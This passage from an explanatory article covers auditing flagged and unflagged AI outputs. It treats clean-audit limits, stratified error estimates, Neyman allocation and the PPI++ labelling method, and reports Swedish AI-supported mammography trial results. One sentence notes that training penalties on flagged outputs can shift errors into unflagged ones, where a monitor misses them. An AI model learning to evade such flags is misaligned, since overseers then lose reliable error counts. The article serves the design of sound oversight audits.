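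An error rate of 1% would mean 90 errors among 9,000 outputs, so the clean audit does not rule out the 80 that are there. With 80 errors present, about 7% of such audits would find none. Lowering the upper limit from 90 errors to 10 would take about 2,700 checks with no errors found. Lonkar likewise proves, for document recognition, that the upper limit on risk stays above zero when a test finds no errors.

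Most audits of this size would find a few errors. To estimate the total, the developer scales up each group separately:

estimated total = N_f · (e_f / n_f) + N_u · (e_u / n_u)

N is the number of outputs in a group, n the number checked and e the number of errors found, with f for flagged and u for unflagged. In the example, reviewers check all 1,000 flagged outputs and find 120 errors. If they also find 3 errors in the 300 unflagged outputs they check, the estimated total is 120 + 90 = 210 errors. Pooling the 1,300 checks without weights would give an error rate of 9.5%, when the true rate is 2%.

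Each unflagged error that the audit finds adds 30 to the estimate, so chance makes a large difference:

| Errors found in 300 checks | Chance of this result | Estimated unflagged errors | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 18% | 30 | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 60 | 67% |
| 3 | 22% | 90 | 57% |
| 4 | 15% | 120 | 50% |
| 5 or more | 13% | 150 or more | 44% or less |

The true recall is 60%. Cronin and Vickers show the same instability in published research. One study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases among the women it verified. A single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. A much larger heart study found 32 missed cases, and changing that number to 25 or 40 would have moved its 65% estimate by only three points.

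The precision of the estimate therefore depends mainly on how many missed errors the audit finds. If it finds k, the estimated number of misses is typically off by a fraction of about 1/√k. Reducing that fraction to 20% requires finding about 25 missed errors, which would take some 2,800 checks in the example.

Cronin and Vickers also showed why the choice of cases matters, using simulations of 5,000 patients and a test with an AUC of 0.750. (The AUC is the chance that an ill patient scores higher than a healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) In one version, 60% of patients had the definitive test, but almost none of the 30% with the lowest scores did. The middle 95% of the corrected estimates ran from 0.552 to 0.819. In another, only 10% of patients had the definitive test, but they were spread fairly evenly over the range of scores, and the estimates ran from 0.677 to 0.820. The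 second version gave a more reliable answer with one-sixth as many definitive tests because more of them were done on low-scoring patients, where the missed cases were.

These calculations assume that reviewers notice every error. If they missed 30%, as people did with the rarest targets in the visual search experiment described earlier, the upper limit after a clean audit would rise from 90 errors to about 129, and the chance of a clean audit with 80 errors present would rise from 7% to 15%. The developer could measure how many errors reviewers miss by adding outputs with known errors to the queue, which would also make errors less rare there.

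An audit done during training also goes out of date, because a penalty on flagged outputs can make unflagged errors more common. Small audits are poor at detecting this increase. If the number of unflagged errors doubled from 80 to 160, a second audit of 300 outputs would still have about a one-in-five chance of finding no more errors than the first.

### Catching errors and measuring them

Reviewers who want to catch as many errors as possible should start with the flagged outputs, because 12% of them are wrong, compared with 0.89% of the unflagged outputs. If the goal is to estimate the total number of errors, they should concentrate on whichever group contributes most to the uncertainty in that total.

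The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the rule for this in 1934. If every check takes the same effort, the number of checks in each group should be proportional to

N · √(p · (1 − p))

where N is the size of the group and p its error rate. The square root is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome. For the flagged outputs, the formula gives 1,000 × 0.325 = 325. For the unflagged ones, it gives 9,000 × 0.094 = 845. About 72% of the checks should therefore go to the unflagged outputs. Each of them is less uncertain than a flagged output, but there are nine times as many.

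The table compares four ways to use 1,000 checks. The last column gives the standard error of the estimated total, whose true value is 200.

| Plan | Flagged outputs checked | Unflagged outputs checked | Errors caught on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch as many as possible | 1,000 | 0 | 120 | no estimate |
| Mostly catch | 700 | 300 | 87 | 48 |
| Neyman's rule | 278 | 722 | 40 | 34 |
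| Ignore the flag | about 100 | about 900 | 20 | 42 |

Neyman's rule gives the most precise estimate but catches a third as many errors as the first plan. Moving 300 checks from flagged to unflagged outputs catches about 33 fewer errors but gives a rough estimate of the total. The 72% share applies only to checks made for measurement. If reviewers already check every flagged output for protection, only the unflagged outputs remain uncertain, so all further measurement checks should go to them.

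### Learning where labels are needed

Neyman's rule requires knowing the error rates that the audit is meant to discover. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) proposes a method that learns where human labels are needed while it collects them. Its main example is a survey with many questions, where the aim is to estimate the average human answer to each question. An AI model predicts everyone's answers cheaply, but collecting real answers costs money.

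Their estimator, an existing one called PPI++, is

average human answer + λ · (average prediction for everyone − average prediction for the people who answered)

Suppose 50 people give an average answer of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI's predictions average 0.55 for those 50 people and 0.50 for the whole population, which suggests that the sample leans high. The system corrects for this by subtracting λ times the difference between the two averages. With λ = 0.8, the estimate is 0.60 − 0.8 × (0.55 − 0.50) = 0.56. The system chooses λ between 0 and 1 to minimise the variance of the difference between the human answer and λ times the prediction. That minimum variance, A, measures how hard the question is, and the variance of the estimate is about A/n after n human answers.

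One more answer reduces this variance by about A/n². After three answers to every question, the system therefore gives the next one to the question with the highest value of

w · (Â + bonus) / (c · n²)

where w is the question's importance, c the price of an answer and Â the current estimate of A. If two equally important questions have ten answers each and difficulties of 4 and 1, their values without the bonus are 0.04 and 0.01, so the harder question comes first. The bonus is larger for questions with few answers. It protects against a question that looks easy only because its first few answers happened to agree. Unlike a gate, the rule never abandons a question.

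Ye and colleagues prove that their allocation approaches the best possible one as the budget grows, but the version they analyze uses a different bonus from the one in their experiments.

In simulations with 100 questions, the method needed 17.9% to 22.7% fewer labels than an equal split to reach the same accuracy. Both used the same estimator, so the saving comes from the allocation. The saving depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. With 2,000 labels, the method's squared error was 24% lower than the equal split's when difficulty varied widely, but only 3% lower when it varied little.

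The gains were much smaller on real data. Ye and colleagues used 68 questions from a survey of about 2,000 people and had GPT-4.1-mini predict each person's answers from their profile. The method needed 2.5% to 4.5% fewer labels than an equal split once the budget reached 2,000. With fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, the equal split was more accurate.

Ye and colleagues trace the weakness at small budgets mainly to yes-or-no questions. When nearly all the early answers to such a question agree, its estimated difficulty falls, and the system turns to other questions while its estimate is still wrong. This matters for audits, where nearly all the answers are "no error". In the running example, three checks of unflagged outputs would find no errors 97% of the time. When they found none, the estimated variance would be zero, and only the bonus would keep the system checking that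 group. Ye and colleagues found that a larger bonus reduced the problem.

The estimator could also help with an audit. An AI judge could mark all 9,000 unflagged outputs while people checked a random 300. If the judge missed the same errors as the flag, its verdicts would barely predict which outputs people find wrong. The best λ would then be near zero, and the estimate would rest on the human checks. The shared error would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it. However, an audit that finds only about three errors gives little information for setting λ.

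### A screening trial that counted its misses

In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, researchers later counted the cases that a selective system missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to AI-supported screening.

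In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10, so low-risk scans received less review but a person still read every one. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer...* that 7.2% of scans scored 10 and that radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings than in the standard group.

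Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report the trial's interim results in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening trial*. Scans with a score of 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers detected in the AI group, a recall of 85% and a lift of about 12. The other 36 cancers were in scans read by a single radiologist, and screening would have missed them without that reading.

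The 85% counts only cancers that radiologists found, so it is subject to verification bias. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software in which a score of 10 covered 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening, but only 45% of those found between screenings. If those rates held for the cancers in the trial's standard group, overall recall would be about 77%. The score still did far better than chance on the missed cancers.

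To count misses, the researchers followed the women for two years and recorded interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts:

| | AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
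| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support, but not significantly so, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, quotes them acknowledging that the trial lacked the statistical power to show a reduction.

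Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Some of the 76 extra cancers might never have caused harm, though Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early tumours, which are the most likely to be harmless. Interval cancers are also an imperfect count of misses, because radiologists could have spotted only 20% to 30% of them on the earlier scan, according to estimates that ecancer cites.

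The trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from dividing the readings by risk, because the software also marked suspicious areas on scans with scores of 8 to 10 and radiologists could see the risk scores. The researchers intended the scores to make radiologists less inclined to call women back after a low-risk scan and more alert to cancer in a high-risk one. Showing the scores may improve screening, but an audit meant to measure how often a flag misses errors should hide the flag from reviewers, who could be less likely to notice an error if they know the output was not flagged.

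Another 2026 trial, summarised by France's Institut national du cancer, tested a strategy in which no radiologist read low-risk scans. It reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers, but called back 14.8% more women. A screening programme using this strategy would need a very large audit to measure how many cancers it missed without waiting for later diagnoses. In the Swedish interim results, radiologists found about one cancer per 5,000 scans with scores of 1 to 7. If cancers were equally rare among the unread scans, a random audit would have to cover about 15,000 of them to find three.
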